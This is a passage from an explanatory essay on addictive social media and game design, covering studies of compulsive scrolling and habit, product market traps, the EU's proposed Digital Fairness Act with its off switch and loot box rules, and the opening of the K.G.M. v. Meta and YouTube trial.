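A company that wants only to please its users can make the same mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the host refills the bowl, the guest will probably eat the new crisps in either case.

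In their model, an impulsive part and a reflective part of the user share control. The reflective part decides whether to open the app, and after each video there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. The impulsive part reacts only to what is on the screen. With probability *p* the video appeals to it, and the next one begins before the reflective part has a chance to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call content with a high *p* "moreish". Ruth therefore watches some videos that she wants, and may then watch others after she has had enough. On average:

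*videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

The first term counts the wanted videos and the second the unwanted ones. Suppose that a wanted video is worth 2 to Ruth, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and whatever else she could do with the time is worth 1. She then gains 1 from each wanted video and loses 1 from each unwanted one:

*net benefit = 1/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)*

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total watched | Net benefit |
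|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The company sees only how many videos Ruth watches. If it changes the feed and her sessions grow from five videos to eight, it can't tell whether she is better off by 3 or worse off by 3. If it keeps raising *p*, her sessions grow to ten videos, at which point the app gives her no net benefit. If it raises *p* any further, her reflective part stops opening the app and her use falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a company can change only *p*, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

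Changes to a feed usually have mixed effects, since a funnier video may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. To find out which effect is larger, a company can survey users about whether they regret the time they spent, or check whether some users are leaving altogether while the rest stay longer. It can also insert a break. A user who is still enjoying the feed will carry on afterwards, but one who was staying only on impulse will probably leave. The company can also test the effect of autoplay. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

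An important assumption of the model is that the reflective part's wishes are what the person really wants and that the impulsive part's pleasure has no weight. If each unwanted video gave Ruth enjoyment worth 0.8, she would lose only 0.2 by watching it, and the third feed in the table would be worth 4.4 to her instead of 2. It would still be worse than the original feed, but not by enough to justify much interference.

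A feed can keep people longer than they wish without anyone having manipulated them. On Noggle's account, a company that sincerely believes longer sessions make users happier is mistaken rather than manipulative. The company loses that excuse once it learns from its own surveys that people regret the extra time.

### Rational addiction and the test of self-control

Some economists doubt that heavy users are making a mistake. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction, in which people know that using a product now will make them want it more later, and take this into account. In their theory, someone who takes up smoking has weighed the pleasure against the later cravings and judged it worthwhile. If heavy users of social media are like this, a government has no more reason to protect them from their habit than to protect a pianist whose desire to play grows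 with practice.

Models of self-control problems, such as Laibson's, drop the assumption that people carry out their plans. Ruth decides on Sunday to scroll less on Monday, but she scrolls as much as ever. Habit makes this worse, because the extra hour she spends scrolling on Monday makes scrolling more tempting on Tuesday.

These theories predict different behaviour. A rational addict who learns that scrolling will become expensive in three weeks starts to cut back now, so that her habit is weaker when the price rises. She would not pay for a tool that locks her out of her apps, because she expects to choose well without it, whereas someone who knows she has a self-control problem would pay for one.

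Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) tested both predictions in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers told a random group three weeks in advance that they would be paid $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over a three-week period. They also gave a random group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users who reached it could not lift it immediately.

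The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After it ended, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three after that. This is evidence of habit, which both theories allow for. But a rational addict would also have cut back in the weeks before the payment began, in anticipation of it. People did so only about 12% as much as the study's model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit. Strangely, they seem to have known about the habit, since they correctly forecast that their use would stay lower after the payment stopped.

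The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set them, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, which a rational addict would not do either.

The long-run effect is larger than 22 minutes, because scrolling less now weakens the desire to scroll later. The payment allows a rough estimate of how much larger. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day while people were earning money, then by 19 and 12 minutes in the next two three-week periods. If the reductions kept shrinking at that rate, to about 8 minutes in the next period and so on, all those after the payment ended would add up to about 52 minutes a day, nearly as much as the reduction during it. A permanent change should therefore have nearly twice its immediate effect, or about 42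 minutes rather than 22. Allcott and colleagues' full model gives 48 minutes, or 31% of all use.

The effect varied widely around that average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, and about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Limits were surprisingly popular in Allcott and colleagues' study, given that most of the frequent sports bettors in Brown and colleagues' experiment avoided limits that would restrict them. One likely reason is that Allcott and colleagues' surveys guided people through setting limits to match the use they considered ideal. The researchers expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. The participants had also volunteered for a study of phone use at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms.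 When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, their estimate of excess use rose.

People can overuse social media without being seriously harmed. In their later brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. With 48 minutes of excess use a day, that is about 28 cents per excess hour, so on average people would have only slightly preferred to do something else with that time. The loss comes to about $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. These figures make a strong case against banning social media, provided they measure what people would lose if it disappeared.

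### Paying for everyone to leave

Estimates like these usually come from asking people what payment they would accept to leave a platform while everybody else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students this question about four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They then asked what payment each student would accept if the researchers were also offering money to other participants at the university to leave. Finally, they asked how each student would value having all the participants, themselves included, leave together. The answers had real stakes, because the researchers could hold students to them and promised to carry out the joint departure if two-thirds of the university signed up.

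| Four weeks without the platform | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leaving when others have offers to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among students who did not use the platforms, an even larger share would pay to have them switched off at their university: 83% for TikTok and 56% for Instagram.

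The averages for TikTok users show how someone can want $55 to leave alone and yet pay to have everyone leave. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 over four weeks. Leaving alone is $55 worse, so being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is worth −$79. A student who has only these two options is right to stay, but by staying she makes it a little harder for the next student to leave.

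An economist who sees the student refuse $50 to leave TikTok will infer that it makes her at least $50 better off. That is true compared with being the only one to leave. But her choices can't show whether she would prefer a campus without TikTok, because nobody has offered her one. Unlike Ruth, who breaks her own plan at midnight, this student carries hers out. She could have perfect self-control, know all the facts and face no manipulation, and still use a product that she wishes did not exist.

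Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The main reason students gave for staying was the fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a brief for policymakers, reports that among people who used a platform but wished it didn't exist, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave this as their main reason. Companies can profit from such fears by making it more unpleasant not to use their products. Apple, for example, has iPhones show messages from other makers' phones in green bubbles, which marks out people who don't own an iPhone.

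Getting people out of such a trap is barely paternalistic. Mill, in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), imagined factory workers who would all gain from a nine-hour day at the same wages, though each would gain more by working ten hours while the others worked nine. He thought they might need a law to act on their shared judgement. A student who would pay for everyone to leave a platform wants the same kind of help.

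In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, about 40% of TikTok's users and just over half of Instagram's would not pay to have everyone leave the app. Closing either app would override these users' choices for the sake of the others. Mill's warning about majorities applies here, since some students who want an app closed may simply dislike seeing their friends on their phones. To check for a general hostility to apps, the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps and found that students wanted to keep them, but this doesn't rule out a particular dislike of TikTok.

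The size of the trap is uncertain too. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually unhappy with the platforms. When the researchers asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% said yes, though 60% had been willing to pay for users to leave together. More Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app (57%) than would pay (46%). The two questions are not quite the same, since someone may welcome a month without an app at their university but miss it if it closed for good.

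Closing a single app might also achieve less than these students hope. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared one person leaving TikTok with a ban that removes every American user at once. People valued other social apps much more under the ban, presumably because everyone else would be moving to them. Users could then become trapped on another app. In their brief, Bursztyn and colleagues therefore see the clearest case for restricting features that make people afraid to be absent, on any app. The streak seems to be such a feature, since anyone who takes a day off also ends it for a friend.

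### Quitting, pausing and changing the feed

People who quit social media feel slightly better, which is what we would expect if feeds make many people worse off. In a 2025 study described in Allcott and colleagues' brief, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for a further five weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on an index of well-being. In an earlier four-week trial with Facebook, the gain was 0.09. If well-being follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

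The trap gives one reason these gains are small. A person who quits for a trial gives up her feed, but her friends still arrange their parties on it. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that such trials can't show what would happen if everybody quit, or what happened when everybody joined. The trials are also short, and quitting may not undo what joining did. Someone who has spent two years learning to compare herself with strangers may not lose the habit in three weeks. Felton does not conclude that the true effect is large, since the benefits of quitting might also fade. Trials that randomly assign whole friend groups or schools would be more informative.

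Researchers have also tried to help people stop scrolling without asking them to quit the apps. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, studied 104 people for a week as they scrolled through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. Whenever someone had scrolled for 15 minutes, the researchers' app did one of three things at random. It showed a message suggesting a break, gradually covered the video with dots, or made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. The typical participant stopped 7 seconds after the message appeared, 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the first dots.

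Meinhardt and colleagues had expected the gradual methods to work better, since people often resent abrupt interruptions. But people with little self-control stopped sooner with the message than with the vibrations, while the method made little difference for people with a lot of self-control. This fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a break helps by returning control to the reflective part of the mind. Someone who stops within seconds of a polite suggestion probably didn't much want to watch the next video.

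But the participants had volunteered for a study about scrolling, and some may have stopped because they thought they were supposed to. About 14% of the recorded breaks ended within five minutes, and the true share of such short breaks was probably higher because the app did not record returns that lasted under 15 minutes. Since everyone received some kind of interruption, the study can't show how much scrolling the messages prevented overall.

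Changing the feed itself may work better than interrupting it. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people reported 21% less distraction after the researchers disabled features such as endless scrolling. But the kind of change matters. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite a study in which users had to interact with each post before moving on to the next. These users paid more attention to the posts but found the constant tapping frustrating.

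A limit that people can lift after a short wait is a compromise between a suggestion and a block. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some participants who reached their limit could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. If the urge to continue passes quickly, even a two-minute wait means Ruth is deciding whether to use the app at a time when the urge will be weaker. If she needs to reach her sister, she is delayed by only two minutes. Most limits built into phones have no wait, so she can dismiss them when she is most tempted to.

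### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Allcott and colleagues measured what they call "digital addiction", meaning habit combined with a lack of self-control. Psychiatrists use "addiction" more strictly. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists the usual signs of addiction as difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal symptoms and continued use despite harm.

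Many people use the word "addiction" for much milder problems. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, a 23-year-old says she is addicted because she constantly worries about keeping her phone charged. Questionnaires can also set a low threshold. Allcott and colleagues counted often checking one's phone on waking as a sign of moderate addiction. Over 70% of their participants did this, and they could easily include people who use their phone as an alarm clock.

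The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram at least once a month, according to Nautilus. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% reported symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit, meaning that a cue such as boredom or a buzzing phone sets off the behaviour without much thought. In a second study, they found that calling this use an addiction can itself do harm, because people who thought of their use that way felt less able to control it and blamed themselves more.

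The 2% figure is based on people's reports of their own symptoms, which some may understate. It is still compatible with the finding that a third of use is excessive, because Ruth can lose an hour that she wanted for sleep without craving the app in the morning or suffering when her battery dies. The trap on campus involves no compulsion either. The estimate of excess use comes from limits that people set and kept, so it does not depend on what the behaviour is called.

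The dispute affects how far a government may go. If few users act under compulsion, Feinberg's case for stopping involuntary choices covers few of them. People acting out of habit can stop once something draws their attention to what they are doing, as most of Meinhardt and colleagues' participants did within a minute. Habit is therefore a much better reason for pauses, limits and better defaults than for closing the app to adults. Warnings that call feeds addictive could backfire if they persuade users that they have no control.

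Allcott and colleagues suggest defining a feature as addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it when it is there. This definition doesn't depend on a diagnosis. If people would choose to keep the feature, it is merely engaging, however much time they spend on it. A company could apply this test now by asking a random group of users whether they want autoplay for the coming week. Those who want it could keep it while others turned it off. The EU's proposed law would give users a switch of this kind.

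## The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act: an off switch for addictive features and limits on loot boxes

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed requiring companies to let people switch off app features that encourage compulsive use. The rule is part of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the EU's main law on unfair selling, a directive from 2005. Before it becomes law, the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, and they may change it a good deal. Companies would then have 12 months to comply. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal about children, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the binding provisions of an EU text.

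### What would count as unfair

The 2005 rules are a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law, so the EU now has 27 versions of them. A regulation applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives enforcement as the more important reason for the change, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. The Commission could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities handle a cross-border case, the maximum fine would still be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

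EU consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions". Ruth pays nothing to scroll at midnight, so a company could argue that she has made no transaction for the law to protect. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) of the proposed Act would address this by counting the decision to continue using a service as a transactional decision. The test in the 2005 directive is whether a practice impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. The Commission says it has kept the directive's substance. This test is close to soft paternalism because it concerns how someone came to decide, not whether the decision was wise.

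The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The old wording mentioned infirmity, age and credulity. Article 5(3) would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", so a man who starts betting heavily the week after his wife's death might qualify, though someone who is just tired one evening probably would not. But in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, points out that exhaustion and loneliness also change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such states from behaviour.

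CCIA Europe, a technology trade body, argues in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) that this wording might require companies to monitor users for signs of addiction or money trouble, since they would be expected to foresee these harms. The worry is reasonable for a shop that knows nothing about its customers, but less convincing for a company that already uses Ruth's behaviour to predict which notification will bring her back. The articles on personalised advertising and pricing specify that companies need not process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable, and legislators could add the same sentence to the general test.

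### Dark patterns

In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that trick people into doing things they did not mean to do. Article 10 would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" and any that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer and data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every company that deals with consumers through a website or app.

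An annex lists practices that would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. Stanciuc (2026) counts ten in *Digital Fairness Act*, including false claims that stock is low, pre-ticked extras, pop-ups that nag, fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing.

Such tricks can be very effective. For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. When people could simply accept or decline, 11% accepted. When the screen recommended the plan and refusing took an extra step, 26% accepted, and with several more obstacles, 42% did. Tripling the monthly price made little difference. An economist who inferred the plan's value from these sales would overestimate how many people wanted it, since most of the buyers accepted only because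 the screens made refusing difficult.

Most of the blacklist therefore does not really conflict with autonomy. These practices rely on people being confused or tired, and few customers who understood them would want them back. The general ban is harder to apply because regulators and judges would have to decide whether an endless feed manipulates anybody. Philosophers who study manipulation also disagree about products that work by being fast and absorbing.

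CCIA Europe objects that a ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider could also prohibit reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. An exemption for security messages would solve this. Without the ban, an app could ask Ruth every evening whether she wants to turn autoplay back on, and she would probably say yes eventually.

### Why the Commission chose an off switch

Article 17 covers features that companies design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that they could reasonably expect to encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, adds notifications that the user did nothing to trigger. Companies could still build these features and leave them on, but would have to let users turn them off. The proposal has no exclusion for gambling,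 according to Tupikova (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object*, so betting apps would probably have to offer an off switch too. The European Lotteries, an industry association, wants legislators to add an exclusion.

The Commission had considered going further. BHRRC, a centre that tracks companies' human rights records, reports that options in early 2025 included having such features off by default. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) called for this in February. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning the features off by default for everyone in its impact assessment, but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil the experience for consumers.

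The worry about consumers' experience is a good reason for caution. Alan likes it when the next episode starts by itself, and he would have to find a setting to get that back. The worry about business models is weaker. If a company lost money because people who enjoy autoplay never got round to turning it on, those viewers would lose something too. But if people preferred to stop watching, the company's revenue had depended on viewing they did not want. The Commission would need to know how much of the lost revenue came from unwanted viewing before treating the loss as a reason against the default.

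Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the Commission's consultation counts against its choice of an off switch. Among respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in to such features. This is weak evidence about Europeans in general, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and the 58% is a share only of those who already wanted EU action. Even in that group, a large minority did not favour opting in. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, which suggests they were more worried about the subject than most people.

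The impact assessment estimates that the whole package would prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. This is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. Article 17's share of this benefit depends on how many people use the off switch.

### How strongly defaults decide outcomes

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent to organ donation across Europe. In Germany, where people had to sign up, 12% had consented, compared with over 99% in Austria, where the law assumed consent unless people objected. Germans and Austrians are unlikely to differ that much in their attitudes to donation. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 42% of people agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. The last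 result suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in rate understated this.

Defaults do not always have such large effects. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. The effect varied widely between studies and was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

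Apple's rules on tracking are a closer comparison to Article 17. For years, iPhone owners could limit advertisers' tracking through a setting, but only a minority used it. In 2021 Apple began requiring every app to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Part of that revenue had come from people who objected to tracking when asked but had never looked for the setting.

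Suppose that, on reflection, 40 out of 100 users would want autoplay off and 60 would want it on, but only a quarter of each group ever changes a setting. The table shows how many users end up with the setting they wouldn't want on reflection, assuming that those who are required to choose pick the one they would.

| Rule | Has autoplay but does not want it | Wants autoplay but does not have it |
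|---|---|---|
| On, with an off switch | 30 | 0 |
| Off, with an on switch | 0 | 45 |
| The app asks before the first video | 0 | 0 |

The Commission's option would leave fewer people with a setting they don't want than turning autoplay off by default would (30 against 45). But the two mistakes may not be equally bad. Someone who misses autoplay has to tap the screen between videos, while someone who has it against her wishes may lose an hour's sleep. If unwanted autoplay does, on average, more than one and a half times as much harm as missing autoplay, turning it off by default is better (30 × 1.5 = 45). The 45 would probably also shrink over time, because people who miss autoplay notice its absence whenever a video ends. People who have autoplay but don't want it get no such reminder, because autoplay removes the pause in which they might have thought about turning it off.

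The figures in the table are invented, and the share of people who change a setting probably differs between the two groups. Ruth can turn autoplay on when she wants another video, but to turn it off she has to think ahead while she is not tempted, as she would to join a self-exclusion register. The switch will therefore work best for people who know they have a problem and plan around it. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues found in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (2021) that defaults have more influence on people with less money, less education or less knowledge of the subject. If this is also true of apps, a protective default would most help the people who are least likely to find the switch.

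A default is also of little use if people must reconfirm it when they are most tempted to override it. In 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, which they could lift by entering a passcode. In tests, the tool cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to company documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR reported in 2024. An autoplay setting avoids repeated confirmation because a person can turn it off once and forget about it. Schaffner and colleagues asked a group of American Netflix users to disable autoplay, and found that they watched less each day and in shorter sessions.

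The evidence favours having the app ask users to choose at sign-up. This leaves every option in place, takes Alan a few seconds and lets Ruth answer while she is calm. Users' answers would also show their considered preferences better than either default, since someone who never changes a setting may be content with it or may not know it exists. Laibson's pension figures support this option, since far more employees joined when their employer made them choose than when they had to sign up themselves.

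Domínguez de Olazábal predicts that companies will surround the off switch with confusing menus, as they did with consent to tracking in cookie banners, and then blame the EU for the resulting annoyance. In a small experiment reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that moving the reject button off a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The proposal has some defences against such designs. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines its digital rules, and services would ask people about autoplay when they joined, rather than on every page. However, if companies chose the wording and the size of the buttons, many people would still end up with the answer that suited the company.

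### Whether the rule goes too far

Other critics think even an off switch is unjustified. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that "addictive design" is a made-up category, that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a rule about "excessive" use could just as well cover books or television. Psychiatrists do not recognise social media addiction, but Article 17 also covers excessive use, which the experiment with time limits found to be common.

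The complaint about books is harder to answer, because "excessive" needs a standard. If officials decide how much scrolling is too much, they are applying their own standard to how other people spend their time. The Commission could instead define excessive use as more than each user would choose in advance, the standard Allcott and colleagues suggest. That definition would not cover a good novel, since hardly anyone would pay to have the suspense taken out.

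An off switch also limits the harm a vague definition can do. If regulators wrongly classify a harmless feature as addictive, the company has to build a setting that nobody uses. Turning the feature off by default would inconvenience everyone who liked it, and a ban would take it away from them. A government that is unsure which features are harmful has good reason to start by requiring off switches or having users asked whether they want a feature, and to keep stronger measures for features that many people reject when asked.

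Domínguez de Olazábal warns, however, that a company could cite its off switch to defend some of the features in Article 17 that might already be unlawful as manipulative design or unfair practices. That would be a bad result because, if a streak works by deceiving people, an off switch protects only those who are well-informed enough to use it.

### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

Companies also say that the EU has enough rules. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the consultation that existing law deals with these harms. CCIA Europe wants the Commission to enforce that law before writing more. The main example is the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental and physical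 health.

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under this law in February 2024, partly over addictive design. That April it opened a second case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for things such as gift cards. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made that commitment binding. In February 2026 the Commission sent TikTok preliminary findings in the first case that its endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not final and to which it has a right to reply. The Commission can end such a case by accepting commitments or fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is also examining Snapchat's design.

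The TikTok findings are hard to reconcile with Article 17. The Commission criticised TikTok's screen-time tools because users could easily dismiss them, and suggested that the company might have to change its basic design, for instance by disabling endless scroll over time and introducing effective breaks at night. Yet in the Digital Fairness Act it proposes to rely on a tool that people must find and use for themselves. If the Digital Services Act works, one could defend the difference by arguing that the largest platforms do the most harm and have the money for tailored remedies, while a general law also has to suit a small games studio. But two years passed between the opening of the TikTok case under that Act and the preliminary findings. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), three researchers who called in May for an ambitious new law, argued that the Digital Services Act's scope and enforcement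 are not enough to prevent harmful design.

### Loot boxes

For loot boxes, the proposal goes beyond an off switch. These are virtual packages that video game players buy without knowing what is inside. In *EA Sports FC*, a football game, people buy packs of cards that might contain a star striker but usually do not. Suppose a pack costs €3 and has a 1% chance of containing the card a player wants. He will need 100 packs on average, which cost €300. He has a 37% chance of still not having the card after 100 packs (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 5% chance after 300 packs, which cost €900.

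Loot box rewards are as unpredictable as a slot machine's, though every box contains something and most games don't let people exchange the contents for money. Spending is similarly concentrated among a small share of buyers. James Close and colleagues (2021) combined surveys of loot box buyers and found that the top 5% of spenders provided about half of the revenue, and that nearly a third of these top spenders were problem gamblers. The surveys don't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. Either way, a company that depends on its biggest spenders probably earns a good deal from people who have trouble stopping.

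Belgium took the strictest approach. In April 2018 its Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in several games were gambling under existing law, so selling them without a licence was a crime. Blizzard removed them from the Belgian version of *Overwatch*, EA stopped selling Belgians the currency used to buy player packs in its football game, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games.

| | Belgium | Digital Fairness Act, as proposed |
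|---|---|---|
| Under-18s | No paid loot boxes | No paid loot boxes |
| Adults | No paid loot boxes without a gambling licence | Allowed, with the odds on display and a way to switch them off |
| Legal basis | Gambling law | Consumer law |
| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison and €800,000, or double where minors are involved | 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases |

For *Breaking Ban* (2023), the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 and found that 82 still made money from random rewards. A year earlier, 77 of the top 100 in Britain, which had no ban, had contained loot boxes. The lists held different games, so the comparison does not prove that the ban had no effect, but it had not removed loot boxes from games in Belgium. Xiao argued that poor enforcement had made matters worse because parents and politicians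 believed that the law protected children, and companies that ignored it could take customers from those that had obeyed.

Belgium's experience mainly shows that the country did not enforce its ban, and is little evidence of whether an enforced ban would be justified. The Commission could impose larger fines, and few publishers could afford to leave the EU market. But a ban that applies only to minors is harder to check. Xiao could test compliance in Belgium by opening each game and looking for loot boxes. Under the proposal, an inspector who found one would also have to establish that the game was directed at minors or that the company knew "with reasonable certainty" that the player was under 18. A 15-year-old who lies about her age in a game for adults may therefore still be able to buy loot boxes.

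For adults, the proposal relies on information and self-control. Games would have to show the odds for each type of item and let people turn loot boxes off. *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes* (Evans, 2026) also mentions spending limits. Games that price items in virtual coins would have to show the price in real money, without assuming a bulk discount, which should help players who have lost track of what a coin costs.

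China already requires companies to publish loot box odds. Xiao and colleagues found that 95.6% of the loot box games they checked there did so, compared with 64% in Britain, where the industry regulated itself. But only 5.5% of the Chinese games showed the odds automatically on the purchase page, the most prominent format. Even prominent odds may not change much, since American sports bettors remained optimistic after seeing their own losses. Players would probably learn more from "This card will cost you €300 on average" than from "1%".

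The switch for adults resembles self-exclusion from a single product, and it suits someone who wants to keep playing the rest of the game better than GAMSTOP does. It won't protect heavy spenders who don't foresee their own behaviour. Belgium's ban covers those people in law, but it also takes packs away from an adult who spends €10 a month on them and enjoys the surprise. A low monthly cap on loot box spending would restrict that adult much less and would still stop the largest losses.

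Age ratings may determine how much of this choice adults keep. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) reports that a leaked draft allowed regulators to treat a game as aimed at minors if its age rating suited under-18s, and to count minors as a significant part of the audience if they made up 25% of it. Two trade bodies read the proposal as covering every game rated below 18 under PEGI, Europe's age-rating system. Since June 2026, PEGI has given games that sell random items a rating of at least 16, which is why *EA Sports FC* moved up from 3. Petrov notices that, oddly, on the trade bodies' reading, the rating that warns parents about loot boxes would itself bring a game under the ban, for adult players too. A publisher that wanted to keep selling packs to adults would then need an 18 rating.

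The same trade bodies, in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), warn that the law would mean "game over" for the European industry, while the consumer organisation BEUC supports it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Germany's games association objects more narrowly that the proposal sets the same bans for a child of 6 and a teenager of 17. Protecting a six-year-old from a random prize draw is easy to justify, but a 17-year-old who is shown the odds and spends her own wages on a pack of cards has a much better claim to decide for herself.

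## Children: the Los Angeles verdict and age limits on social media

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles ordered Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube to pay damages to a woman who had used their products since childhood. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending in American courts, and Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. Many people support limits for children that they would reject for themselves, so it matters how much of the case for interfering depends on the user being a child.

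### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, whom the court called K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley, was 20 when the trial ended. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, four years below Instagram's minimum age. She told the jury that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child, that she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health problems (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

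American law makes such cases hard to bring. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore blamed the design of the apps, especially endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and the jurors were told to disregard the posts and videos she had seen. Her lawyers had to prove that the companies were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care, and that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but it did not have to be the only cause or even the main one.

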